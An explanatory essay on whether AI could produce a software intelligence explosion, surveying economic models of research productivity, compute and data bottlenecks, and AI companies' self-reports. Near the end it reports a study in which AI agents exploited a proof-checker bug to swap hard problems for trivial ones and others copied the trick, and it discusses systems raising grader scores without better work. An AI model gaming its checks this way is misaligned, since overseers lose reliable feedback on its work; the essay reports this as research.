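Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, object that Bloom and colleagues divide each year's growth by the same year's number of researchers, even though research adds to a stock of knowledge that pays off over many years and also loses value. The delay alone probably matters little. If effort grows by 7 per cent a year and takes ten years to pay off, this year's growth came from half as many researchers as there are today. But the same was true in 1971, so the measured rate of decline is unchanged. The loss of value is a bigger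 problem. Pests adapt to pesticides, for example, so some crop research only stops yields from falling, and the measure treats it as effort with no result.

Research productivity could also fall for reasons other than ideas getting harder to find. Bloom and colleagues mention that established companies may do more research just to defend their market position. *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas* argues that people should rule out explanations like this before they conclude anything about ideas themselves. That is a fair warning about any one field, but such explanations are less persuasive for the whole pattern, because the same cause would have to operate in chip design, plant breeding and publicly funded medicine.

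### The burden of knowledge

In 2009 the economist Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones who worked with Bloom) proposed that researchers are slower because they have more to learn. Each discovery adds to what the next generation must master before it can discover anything new. People can respond by studying for longer or by specialising more narrowly and working in teams. He found signs of both, since inventors were getting their first patents later in life and research teams were growing.

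If people have already found the easy ideas, the remaining ones will be hard for an AI too. But if the problem is the time it takes to train a person, AI could largely avoid it, because a language model learns from the literature of every field at once and developers can copy a trained model in minutes.

The burden of knowledge seems too small to explain the whole decline, though. Suppose researchers now spend ten more years of a 40-year career learning, and need twice as many people to produce each idea. Output per person would then fall by a factor of 2.7. The actual fall was 18-fold in chips and 41-fold in the whole economy. Specialisation may do further damage that is hard to measure, because someone who knows only one field will miss ideas that depend on two. An AI that removed the burden could bring a large gain, but ideas would probably still be harder to find than they were in the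 1930s.

### The ideas production function

Economists often describe the progress of a technology with the equation

dA/dt = L^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of the technology, L is research effort and dA/dt is how fast the technology improves.

The parameter λ measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41 per cent if λ is 0.5, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work. Bloom and colleagues assume a λ of 1 in their main results, which show an 18-fold fall in chip research productivity. With a λ of 0.75, the fall would be about 9-fold.

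The parameter β describes how much harder progress becomes as the technology advances. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the growth rate, g:

g = L^λ / A^β

If β is zero, a fixed number of researchers produces the same percentage growth for ever. If β is 0.2, each doubling of the technology cuts the growth rate by 13 per cent unless research effort rises.

For g to stay constant, the top and bottom of the fraction must grow at the same rate. If research effort grows at a rate n, L^λ grows at λn, and A^β grows at βg. So λn = βg, which gives

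g = λn / β

In the long run, growth therefore depends on how fast research effort increases, not on how large it is. If effort stops increasing, the technology keeps improving, but by a smaller percentage each year.

For chips, research effort grew by about 7 per cent a year and the number of transistors by 35 per cent (compounded continuously), so β is about 0.2 if λ is 1. For the whole economy, Bloom and colleagues estimate a β of 3.4. Diminishing returns are therefore much weaker in chips than in the economy as a whole. Research productivity still fell faster in chips, because companies increased research so quickly that they pushed the technology much further.

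### When the technology does the research

Now suppose AI systems do all the research and A is the efficiency of their software. Doubling A lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, so L is proportional to A. If we choose units in which L equals A, the growth rate becomes

g = A^(λ−β)

If λ is greater than β, growth speeds up as the technology improves. If they are equal, growth is exponential, and if λ is smaller, growth slows. This agrees with the earlier rule about doublings, because when λ is 1, each doubling takes 2^β times as much work as the last, which is less than twice as much if β is below 1.

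The two estimates of β from Bloom and colleagues lead to opposite results. With the β for chips, each doubling of the technology takes about 15 per cent more research than the one before, but the number of AI researchers also doubles each time, so growth accelerates. If growth started at 35 per cent a year, the technology would become infinitely good after 3.6 years. With the β for the whole economy, each doubling takes about ten times as much research as the one before, so growth slows.

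The first result shows what the equation implies when researchers are the only input. It can't be a forecast, because infinite technology is impossible. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) extend the analysis to systems with several inputs in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They add up the strength of every route by which better technology speeds its own improvement, and growth accelerates if the total is above 1. In the simple case, the total is (1 − β) + λ. These strengths can change, so growth may accelerate for a while and then stop accelerating when an input runs short. By their rough calculation, AI research is still below the threshold but getting closer.

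### How easily can thinking replace experiments?

The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose research needs thinking, X, and experiments, Z, with equal weight. A standard formula for its output is

Y = (½X^(−r) + ½Z^(−r))^(−1/r), where r = (1 − σ)/σ

In this example, X and Z both start at 1, and only X (thinking) increases. If σ is below 1, r is positive, so X^(−r) shrinks towards zero and output approaches a ceiling of 2^(1/r). That ceiling is 2 when σ is 0.5 (r = 1) and 16 when σ is 0.8 (r = 0.25).

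| σ | Output with 10 times the thinking | With 100 times | With unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |

The row for 0.5 matches Amdahl's law for a project that is half thinking and half waiting.

Ten times the thinking multiplies output by 2.7 if σ is 0.8 and by 3.2 if σ is 1. An economist with noisy data could easily fail to tell these apart, even though output has a ceiling only when σ is 0.8. Evidence from modest increases in research effort is therefore a poor guide to the effect of enormous ones.

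The elasticity, σ, also affects how long an acceleration can last. Suppose the amount of thinking rises in proportion to the technology, experiments stay fixed, and β is 0.2, as it is for chips. Growth then stops accelerating once the amount of thinking reaches 4 times its starting level if σ is 0.5, or 256 times if σ is 0.8. Two people who disagree only about which of these values is right could therefore reach very different forecasts.

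Most of the evidence on σ concerns machines and workers. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) cite a review of many studies in which the average estimate is 0.3, and two recent papers with estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. They also note that the share of American business income paid for the use of computers fell from 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent, even though the amount of computing grew enormously. We would expect this if computers are a poor substitute for other inputs.

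The elasticity of substitution between thinking and experiments could be quite different in biology. It could also rise over time, because people change their methods when one input becomes cheap. Jones and Tonetti find that substitution between machines and workers becomes easier once tasks can move from one to the other. Amodei in effect predicts the same for science when he claims that intelligence "routes around" obstacles.

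### What economists expect from AI

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this kind of model to AI in 2017. They found that growth could explode if AI took over every task in producing both goods and ideas. If people still had to do some essential tasks, those tasks could hold growth back no matter how good AI became at everything else.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Benjamin Jones applies the idea to particular fields of research. How much AI speeds up a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. The same AI could therefore speed up software design a great deal and cancer research much less. Jones uses these factors to quantify what he calls the "marginal returns to intelligence", the quantity Amodei asked economists to think about.

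Jones and Tonetti call the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". They imagine that machines become infinitely productive at tasks that now account for a share s of the economy, and that nothing else changes. Output then rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2 per cent of the American economy, so with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise output by about 2 per cent. Half of all paid work makes up about a third of the economy. If infinitely productive machines did that work, output would rise by less than a fifth with a σ of 0.3, rise by half with 0.5, and more than triple with 0.75.

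These figures leave out what the displaced workers would do. If they moved to the remaining tasks, output would rise further. The calculation also covers only one change, but AI could keep taking over more tasks, including in research.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate that process. In one scenario, automation continues as it has since 1950, and growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. In the other, the whole economy becomes like the computer industry, and growth explodes only around 2060, when machines have taken over the last tasks. Incomes rise slowly for so long because most of the benefit comes only once the weakest links improve.

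Their own history of automation is also evidence of how much growth can come from machines taking over new tasks. They estimate that 87 per cent of productivity growth since 1950 would not have happened if machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks.

However, the estimates depend on answers from ChatGPT's research tool. Jones and Tonetti asked it which tasks machines had taken over and when, a step they call "heroic". Using those answers, they estimate that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. If automation was half as fast as those answers indicate, that minimum falls to 0.1 points. The paper is also preliminary, and they warn that the numbers may change.

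Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) objects that automation arrives too late even in their fastest scenario, where the economy grows by 13 per cent a year in 2040. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30 per cent. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) traces most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to weak links. Economists treat them as a serious constraint on growth, while AI researchers tend to expect machines to take over the remaining tasks soon. An estimate of σ can't settle this disagreement, because the ceiling disappears once no human tasks are left.

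Economists also disagree about how much AI will raise productivity growth. Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that it would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year over the next decade. Aghion and Simon Bunel changed some of his assumptions and got 0.7 percentage points. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl describe the profession as far from a consensus.

Although Charles Jones thinks AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era, he expects its effects on growth to be modest for a decade or two, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026). In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones adds that the risks may come sooner than the benefits. Nearly all the economy's links must improve before it grows much faster, but someone with a powerful AI can do great harm by breaking just one, such as the financial system.

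### Eighteen times as many researchers

Genewein and colleagues accept that research gets harder but doubt that this will slow AI much. The chip industry took more than 40 years to increase its research effort 18-fold. If an AI were as capable as a human researcher, a company could run about 20 times as many copies of it within hours by taking computers off other work, or within weeks by installing new ones. They also estimate that effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers after about 15 months, or somewhat later if spending on hardware did not grow.

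Suppose λ is 1 and the chip industry's research effort jumps 18-fold, then stays at that level. Progress is 18 times faster at first but slows as ideas get harder to find, and after about 14 years the growth rate is back where it started. By then the technology has advanced as far as it would have in 43 years at the original growth rate, so the 18-fold jump in effort has made progress only about three times faster on average over the period.

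Continued growth in the number of AI researchers would matter more. If the number rose tenfold every year, research effort would grow about 34 times as fast as it did in the chip industry. By the formula λn/β, the technology's steady growth rate would also be about 34 times as high, provided nothing else ran short.

Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that their argument covers only the cognitive part of research, and that AI researchers would still have to run experiments and collect data. Whether more computing helps with those tasks depends on the field. If thinking and experiments have equal weight and the amount of experimentation stays fixed, 18 times as much thinking raises research output only 1.9-fold when σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two, is 0.5, and 3.3-fold when it is 0.8.

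The comparison with the chip industry is also incomplete because Bloom and colleagues' 18-fold figure is based on research spending, not on a count of people. Part of that increase paid for clean rooms, machines and test chips, which a company can't copy in a few hours.

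## AI research, where the experiments run on computers

AI research needs none of the cells, patients or chemical reactions involved in most of the slow experiments described so far. To test a new way of training a language model, a researcher changes some code, trains a model with it and measures how well the model performs. No regulator has to approve the experiment, and a machine can carry out every step. The experiments also get faster as the field advances. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. A run that used to take a week would now take about 15 minutes on the same chips.

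AI systems have started to help speed up AI experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives the example of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind program that found ways to cut the training time of language models by 1 per cent. The gain is small, but discoveries in biology rarely shorten later experiments, since learning more about mice doesn't usually make them grow up faster.

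AI research is therefore the hardest case for the view that slow data collection will prevent an intelligence explosion. The fastest forecasts often rely on a software intelligence explosion, in which better algorithms and training methods drive the acceleration while the stock of computer chips stays roughly fixed, so there would be no need to wait for new chip factories.

### What still takes time

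A company's chips limit how many experiments it can run at once. If it gained a million AI researchers but no chips, the researchers would have to share the same computers, and running them would use up part of that computing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, while the final training of its released models took the other 10 per cent. The world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, which is very fast for an industry but slow compared with copying a program.

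The most powerful AI systems also need several months of continuous training in large data centres, as Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson note in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). If each system has to finish a three-month training run before it can help design the next, there can be at most four generations a year, however fast the systems think.

Small, quick experiments can replace some large ones, but some results hold only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for the main phase of training by a factor of 1.5 a year for small models and 2.5 a year for the largest. Over five years, those rates compound to about 8-fold for small models and 98-fold for the largest. A company that tested its ideas only on small models would have missed most of the benefit.

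A more hopeful explanation for the same figures is that developers may have found algorithms that suit large models because they were building large models. If their computing power had stayed fixed, they would have had more reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, and might have found them.

### Can extra researchers make up for scarce computing?

Whether a software intelligence explosion can happen depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution, here between researchers and computing. If σ is above 1, extra thinking can keep raising research output while computing stays fixed, and an explosion requires λ to be greater than β in the ideas equation from the previous section. If σ is below 1, fixed computing caps research output, and an explosion requires β to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider a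 negative β implausible, because human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

The estimate of σ is based on spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations that each cover one company in one year. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers in that period. If a 1 per cent fall in the relative price of computing leads companies to use more than 1 per cent more of it per researcher, σ is above 1, and computing and researchers are good substitutes.

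The first version of the model treats all computing alike and gives a σ of 2.58. The second assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest models. A company can run more of these if it has more computing for research, but fewer if its largest models grow. This version gives a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

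The two versions give opposite answers because they measure the price of research computing differently. The price of a calculation fell, and companies bought so much more computing that its share of their research spending rose. This happens when computing is a good substitute for researchers' labor. But the price of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, because the largest models grew so quickly. By this measure, companies spent a growing share of their budgets on experiments even as these became more expensive, presumably because they had no good alternative.

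Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which version is right. The first uses better data. But if it were correct, accounting for the size of the training runs shouldn't have changed the answer, and doing so changed it completely. This suggests that scale matters, but it doesn't suggest that σ is close to zero.

The weakest part of the data is research computing, which Whitfill and Wu couldn't observe. They assumed that every company in every year used a third as much computing for research as for training its main models, because a news report had given that ratio for OpenAI in 2024. As they point out, this amounts to assuming the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, which could make the second estimate badly wrong. The estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing went on experiments implies a ratio of nine to one rather than one to three. Using the wrong ratio would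 do no harm if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did. The staff counts also include people who don't do research, and some of the wages come from job advertisements.

### The case for an explosion on existing chips

Eth and Davidson argue that a software intelligence explosion is plausible. They measure the returns to software research, which is the number of times software doubles in efficiency when the total research done on it doubles. In the notation of the previous section, this is λ/β, so growth accelerates if the returns are above 1. Their main evidence is a set of estimates by Epoch AI:

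| Field | Returns to software research |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed constraints) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 |
| Satisfiability (checking whether a set of logical conditions can all hold) | 3.5 |

Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant, but its true figure could be anywhere from 0.8 to 2.4. They adjust their overall estimate twice, using judgement rather than measurement. They first raise it to between 1 and 4, because these studies leave out some improvements, such as new abilities and better ways of using a finished model. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because all the studies cover periods when computing power was growing.

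That final range includes very different outcomes. Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes a month. With returns of 2, each doubling takes 71 per cent as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings would fit into about three and a half months if there were no physical limits. With returns of 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, so software would be 8 times better after seven months and 16 times better after fifteen.

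Eth and Davidson suggest several ways around the shortage of computing. More efficient algorithms let the same chips run more experiments. AI researchers could catch mistakes before an experiment starts and stop it as soon as the result is clear. They could also learn from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of the computing. Better algorithms could shorten training runs too. If efficiency rises 30-fold, for example, a company can train a system ten times larger in a third of the time.

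The first of these replies is weaker if researchers need near-frontier experiments. A tenfold gain in efficiency lets a company run ten times as many experiments of a given quality, but it also raises the quality of the company's best system. Whitfill and Wu note that the number of experiments it can run close to that new frontier stays the same. The GPT-4 example also concerns a fairly easy kind of prediction, since forecasting how a known design will perform when it is larger is different from discovering an idea that works only in large models. Eth and Davidson acknowledge the related problem that each increase in computing may have opened up new easy improvements, and this would stop if the chips stayed fixed.

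*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) shows how much the shortage might matter. After the release of ChatGPT, OpenAI's computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of language-model software roughly tripled each year. Ho and Whitfill guess that computing accounts for two-thirds of research spending. Weighting the two inputs accordingly gives returns of about 0.96, almost exactly at the threshold of 1. Their other estimates, based on counts of published papers, are mostly above 1.

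But if the chips stay fixed, only the number of researchers can grow. When σ is exactly 1 and researchers account for a third of research effort, the effective returns are a third as large, and all of Ho and Whitfill's estimates fall below 1. So a fixed supply of computing could prevent a software intelligence explosion even if researchers can partly substitute for it. Under these assumptions, an explosion would require returns above 3 before the reduction, which is near the top of Eth and Davidson's original range of 1 to 4.

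### What new experiments could show

Ho and Whitfill argue that further analysis of the existing data won't settle the dispute. Counts of papers on language models leave out ideas that came from other fields, such as a technique from image recognition that modern language models rely on. The equations also come from studies of whole economies, where research grows by a few per cent a year, and may not apply when it grows by orders of magnitude. Taken literally, they imply that infinitely many researchers could make infinite progress in five minutes. Most of the models also describe an increase in the number of AI researchers, and nobody knows whether one that is twice as clever is worth two of the originals or ten.

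They would rather run experiments on AI research itself. A company could give teams randomly chosen computing budgets and compare how much each team discovers. Other experiments could test whether the methods that work best in small training runs also work best in large ones, or how much of the apparent progress in algorithms comes from better data. Cunningham and colleagues suggest cheaper alternatives, such as giving the budgets to AI agents instead of people, or asking research managers whether doubling their staff or doubling their computing power would help more.

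The main difficulty in Whitfill and Wu's data is that computing, staff and model sizes all grew together. Random budgets would deal with that, but other problems would remain. As the previous section showed, ten times the thinking produces similar results whether σ is 0.8 or 1, and an explosion would involve far larger increases. Ho and Whitfill also point out that few organisations can afford experiments at the scale of the largest models.

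### Adding up the feedback loops

Cunningham and colleagues ask a narrower question: are the feedback loops in AI research strong enough now for progress to keep accelerating without any growth in staff or computing? They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. As the previous section explained, it happens when the strengths of all the loops add up to more than 1. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it, so in their basic model the condition is

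(effect of software on the rate of discovery) + (effect of software on AI's abilities) × (effect of AI's abilities on the rate of discovery) > 1

Each effect is an elasticity. The first measures how existing software makes new improvements easier or harder to find. The other two measure how much better software improves AI's capabilities, and how much more capable AI helps find better software. If the three elasticities are 0.3, 2 and 0.3, the total is 0.3 + 2 × 0.3 = 0.9, so progress slows unless the company adds staff or chips. If AI becomes slightly more useful for research and the last elasticity rises to 0.4, the total is 1.1 and progress accelerates.

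A fuller version adds loops through the economy, in which more capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data. These loops are slower because chips and data centres take time to build, but they could push the total above 1 when the software loops alone fall short.

### Fifteen per cent and nine per cent

To compare the condition with real systems, Cunningham and colleagues measure AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Each doubling of effective computing has added about 4.5 points to the score, and they assume that a doubling of software efficiency does the same. They estimate that software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so efficiency has doubled each time effort doubled. The loop therefore sustains itself if a gain of 4.5 points makes research at least twice as productive,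 or about 15 per cent more productive per point, compounded continuously. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so for the loop to sustain itself, switching to the newer model would have had to make the company's research about 15 per cent more productive.

They then estimate the actual gain since February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its first coding agent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a company survey, Anthropic's engineers said that using Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, compounded. Productivity would have had to rise about elevenfold to reach the threshold.

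Even 9 per cent is probably too high as an average. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated their gains, and a productive engineer still has to share the company's computing power. In a survey by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2 to 4 per cent per point.

However, an average over the whole period is weak evidence about its end. Cunningham and colleagues believe each point of capability is now worth more than it used to be. If the entire fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, it would be 17 per cent per point, which is above the threshold.

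The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that software efficiency triples each year, but they also cite an estimate that it improves tenfold. With the tenfold figure and the same growth in research effort, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, so a gain of 9 per cent would exceed it but a gain of 2 to 4 per cent would not. The calculation is therefore more useful for deciding what AI companies should measure than for showing that an acceleration has not begun.

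An acceleration could also be brief. If a program already uses a chip at half its capacity, for example, improving the program can at most double its speed. AI might quickly improve parts like this, with progress slowing once the rest of the system accounts for most of the cost. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts.

### How long each cycle takes

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a similar condition differently and includes the delay before one improvement helps to produce the next. His reproduction number works much like the k of Fermi's reactor. Suppose a step up in capability could make AI research 30 per cent more productive, but only half of that gain remains after testing, review and the training of the next system. Suppose the step also makes further progress 10 per cent harder. The reproduction number is then 15/10, or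 1.5, which is above the threshold of 1, so the effects of an improvement grow from one cycle to the next.

Cunningham and colleagues' condition can be rearranged into the same form, as the strength of AI's contribution divided by β. Above the threshold, the delay limits how fast the effect of an improvement can grow. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, it can grow at most 2.25-fold in a year, however much research the company does in the meantime. A three-month cycle would raise that limit to about fivefold.

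In Burtsev's basic model, spending more on research speeds up progress without changing the reproduction number, so rapidly rising test scores don't show that AI progress has become self-amplifying. Steady scores don't rule it out either, because a loop that has only just passed the threshold looks like ordinary progress at first. Measurements at one company could also miss a loop that runs through several. Two companies with reproduction numbers of 0.6 would each be below the threshold of 1. If each also gained as much from the other's discoveries as from its own, their joint number would be 1.2, which is above the threshold.

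In Burtsev's simulations, getting from AGI to superintelligence takes 72 years without feedback and less than six months with the strongest feedback he simulates. He chose the feedback strengths to illustrate different kinds of behaviour rather than estimating them from data, so the simulations don't show which outcome is likely.

A minimum cycle time rules out some forecasts but not all the alarming ones. Ord proves that capability can grow without limit by a fixed date only if the cycles keep getting shorter, approaching zero length fast enough. He thinks this is highly unlikely in practice. But growth can still be faster than exponential when every cycle takes the same time. A system that became 2 times better in the first six months, then 4, 16 and 256 times better in the next three cycles, would improve more than 32,000-fold in two years. Long training runs would prevent such growth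 only if they also limited how much each generation could improve on the last.

### What AI companies report about themselves

The most direct evidence comes from AI companies, which measure their own systems and have a commercial interest in the results. Anthropic has reported that its engineers each added about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But progress need not increase as much as the amount of code does. If writing code takes a third of the time on a research project, making it eight times as fast makes the whole project only 1.4 times as fast.

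The company's figure for the share of research work that AI leads, 26 per cent in August 2026, is more relevant. But if that work used to take 26 per cent of researchers' time and now takes none, research as a whole goes only about 1.35 times faster. The true gain could be larger if researchers use the saved time well, or smaller if AI mostly does work that nobody would otherwise have bothered to do.

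Anthropic also compared its models' decisions about what to do next in AI research with those of its human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from about half the time for models from 2025. This improvement may matter more than the amount of code, because better choices can reduce the number of experiments a project needs. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by AI for coding had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started below 1 per cent, and it measures how much OpenAI uses its coding systems, not how much they achieve.

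People's own estimates of how much AI helps them may be unreliable. In a 2025 trial by Joel Becker and colleagues at METR, experienced programmers took longer to finish tasks when they were allowed to use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. AI systems have improved a great deal since then, but that doesn't make people's estimates more reliable.

In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic claimed to see "early signs" of AI building itself, and its co-founder Jack Clark gave a more than 60 per cent chance that an AI will fully train its successor by the end of 2028. Even if he is right, steeply diminishing returns could keep progress from accelerating for long. In *No need to panic about Anthropic's new blog*, Marcus objects that the company has shown only faster coding under human control. Todd takes a middle view in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*,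 arguing that AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to speed up progress greatly.

Some forecasts go much further and predict that AI progress will accelerate from twice its normal speed to 100 times within a few years, even counting the time experiments take. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* calls this "very unlikely". By Amdahl's law, faster thinking alone could speed up progress 100-fold only if experiments now took no more than 1 per cent of the total time.

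Cunningham and colleagues describe a test by METR in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Money spent on human researchers kept producing gains for longer, at an estimated $2,500 for each 1 per cent of extra speed. The agents' result comes from a single run, and a more capable model might have got further. But experiments were cheap and the agents could have bought more, so they seem to have lacked good ideas for using them.

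## Whether broad ability requires practice in the world

An AI system that could automate an AI company's research might still be mediocre at treating patients, running a business or fighting a war, because none of these happens inside a data centre. Forecasts of very fast change usually assume that these other abilities would soon follow. In the scenario *AI 2027*, for example, AI becomes vastly better than the best people at every cognitive task within about a year of taking over coding.

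### Reed's argument

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) that this would not happen. He starts from the claim that AI, like people, can't get good at most things without practice. Current systems are very uneven. They can outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam but are nowhere near able to practise law. AI companies now improve their models largely by building simulated tasks for them to practise on. According to Mechanize, a company that makes such tasks, one engineer spends about a week on each task to correct a single observed failure. Reed doubts that this would be necessary if ability spread easily from one task to another.

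He continues that the data needed for practice does not exist for most tasks. Programmers have put an enormous amount of their actual work on the internet, in the form of code. For most other jobs, the internet has only descriptions, advice and commentary, and training an AI on these is like training a chess program on articles about chess instead of games. Greater sample efficiency, which lets a learner reach a given level of skill with less data, does not help when there is no data.

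Reed also thinks simulation can't fill the gap, because an AI can't build a good practice version of a task unless it knows what success looks like. He cites a finding that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test of software repair. A system trained against a grader like that can raise its score without doing better work, which is Goodhart's law again and the reason for his title. Drawing on the economist Friedrich Hayek, he adds that business has a further problem. Customers reveal what they want by choosing, so some of the data doesn't exist until somebody puts a product on sale.

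He concludes that AI will reach superhuman ability in most fields through slow and expensive use in the economy. He still thinks superintelligence is possible, and he does not expect the world to look normal in 50 years.

Reed's examples from games support only part of this. Anthropic's Claude writes well about the card game Dominion but plays it poorly, so reading is a bad substitute for practice. But because Dominion has fixed rules, a programmer could simulate it and let an AI play itself millions of times, which is how DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess without seeing any human games. His other example, the twelve-hour board game Twilight Imperium, is closer to business or war. He plans his strategy for weeks, but the other players' unexpected moves make it useless within about five minutes.

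The claim that there is no relevant data is also too strong. A newly hired manager has never worked at that company before either, but is usually useful within months because of what they learned elsewhere. The important question is how much practice a very capable newcomer would need.

### Learning algorithms and trained networks

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that a capable newcomer would need little practice, mainly because the algorithms that train networks transfer well between fields, while the trained networks transfer badly. The AlphaZero algorithm learned both chess and Go, though a network trained on chess can't play Go. Engineers developed the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, for text, but it also works for images, sound and robot control. Human brains can learn string theory even though they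 evolved among hunter-gatherers.

On this view, an AI in a data centre would only have to invent an algorithm that learns as efficiently as a person. With that algorithm, it could learn medicine from about as much experience as a medical student gets.

Reed had anticipated something like this and asked how AI researchers could tell a good learning algorithm from a bad one without a varied set of real problems. Forethought suggests developing algorithms on coding and mathematics, then testing them on very different digital tasks, such as the game World of Warcraft, accounting software and government computer systems. The researchers would add a few physical tasks and keep the algorithms that transferred best.

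There is some evidence that this can work. In 2020, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* described a computer search that found a learning rule using only toy environments. The rule also worked on Atari video games, which are far more complex. Google DeepMind later ran a larger search on 57 Atari games and found a rule that also performed well in other games. According to paper notes on *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a search over a more varied set of environments produced a better rule. This gives Forethought's view some support, but it also fits Reed's view that the variety of problems matters.

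All of these environments were computer games, where trying again is very easy. AlphaZero played tens of millions of games to master chess, and an algorithm that needs so many attempts could not be used to learn surgery, even if it would work in principle. AlphaZero and the transformer show that a learning algorithm can be general, but of Forethought's examples, only the human brain is also efficient. The brain proves that such an algorithm is possible, but not that a year of automated research would find it.

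Forethought lists several possible sources of gains in sample efficiency: better training from scratch, better learning from the material a model is given while it works, data that AI generates for itself, and entirely new kinds of AI. It is unsure about the first because it is unclear how much the sample efficiency of training has improved so far. Reed suspects that much of the apparent progress in algorithms came from better data.

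### What Forethought concedes

Forethought accepts that a shortage of data could significantly delay the automation of AI research. It also expects data problems to slow a software intelligence explosion after it starts.

AI systems learned today's methods from millions of tutorials, blog posts and programs. When an AI invents a new method, no such material exists, and the next system would not learn to use the method well from a few AI-written papers. A major discovery could therefore make AI systems worse at research for a while.

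Another is that companies now improve their training data by bringing it closer to the best human work. OpenAI, for example, reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers to build financial models for its systems to learn from. Once the data reaches that level, there are no better people to hire, so AI would have to produce examples better than any that exist.

Forethought expects these data problems to slow every step by about the same proportion, so progress would still accelerate. In its example, AI takes four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, then one more month to reach superintelligence. With data problems, the first step takes six months and the second takes one and a half. Forethought would be surprised if data problems made the whole intelligence explosion take more than twice as long.

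This estimate is a judgement rather than a calculation from data, and it assumes the proportion stays the same. If data problems made the second step seven times slower instead of one and a half times, it would take seven months, and progress would be slowing. That could happen if work gets harder to judge the further it exceeds what people can do. Forethought replies that checking an answer is usually easier than finding it, which is true of proofs and programs but less clearly true of a business strategy.

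Even automated proof checking can give unreliable feedback. Genewein and colleagues describe a study in which a group of AI agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it swap a hard problem for a trivial one. Others copied the trick, although some agents objected and tried to alert the organisers. Genewein and colleagues regard providing reliable feedback for superhuman systems as an unsolved problem that could stall self-improvement.

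### Three hundred years of experience in four months

After a software intelligence explosion, an AI would still have to learn the details of actual jobs. Forethought suggests that 1,000 people in each job could record their screens and wear head cameras for four months. This would give

1,000 people × 4 months = 4,000 months ≈ 333 years of experience

The US government's list has 867 occupations, so covering them all with 1,000 people each would take 867,000 people. At $10,000 per person, this would cost less than $9 billion, which the largest technology companies could afford.

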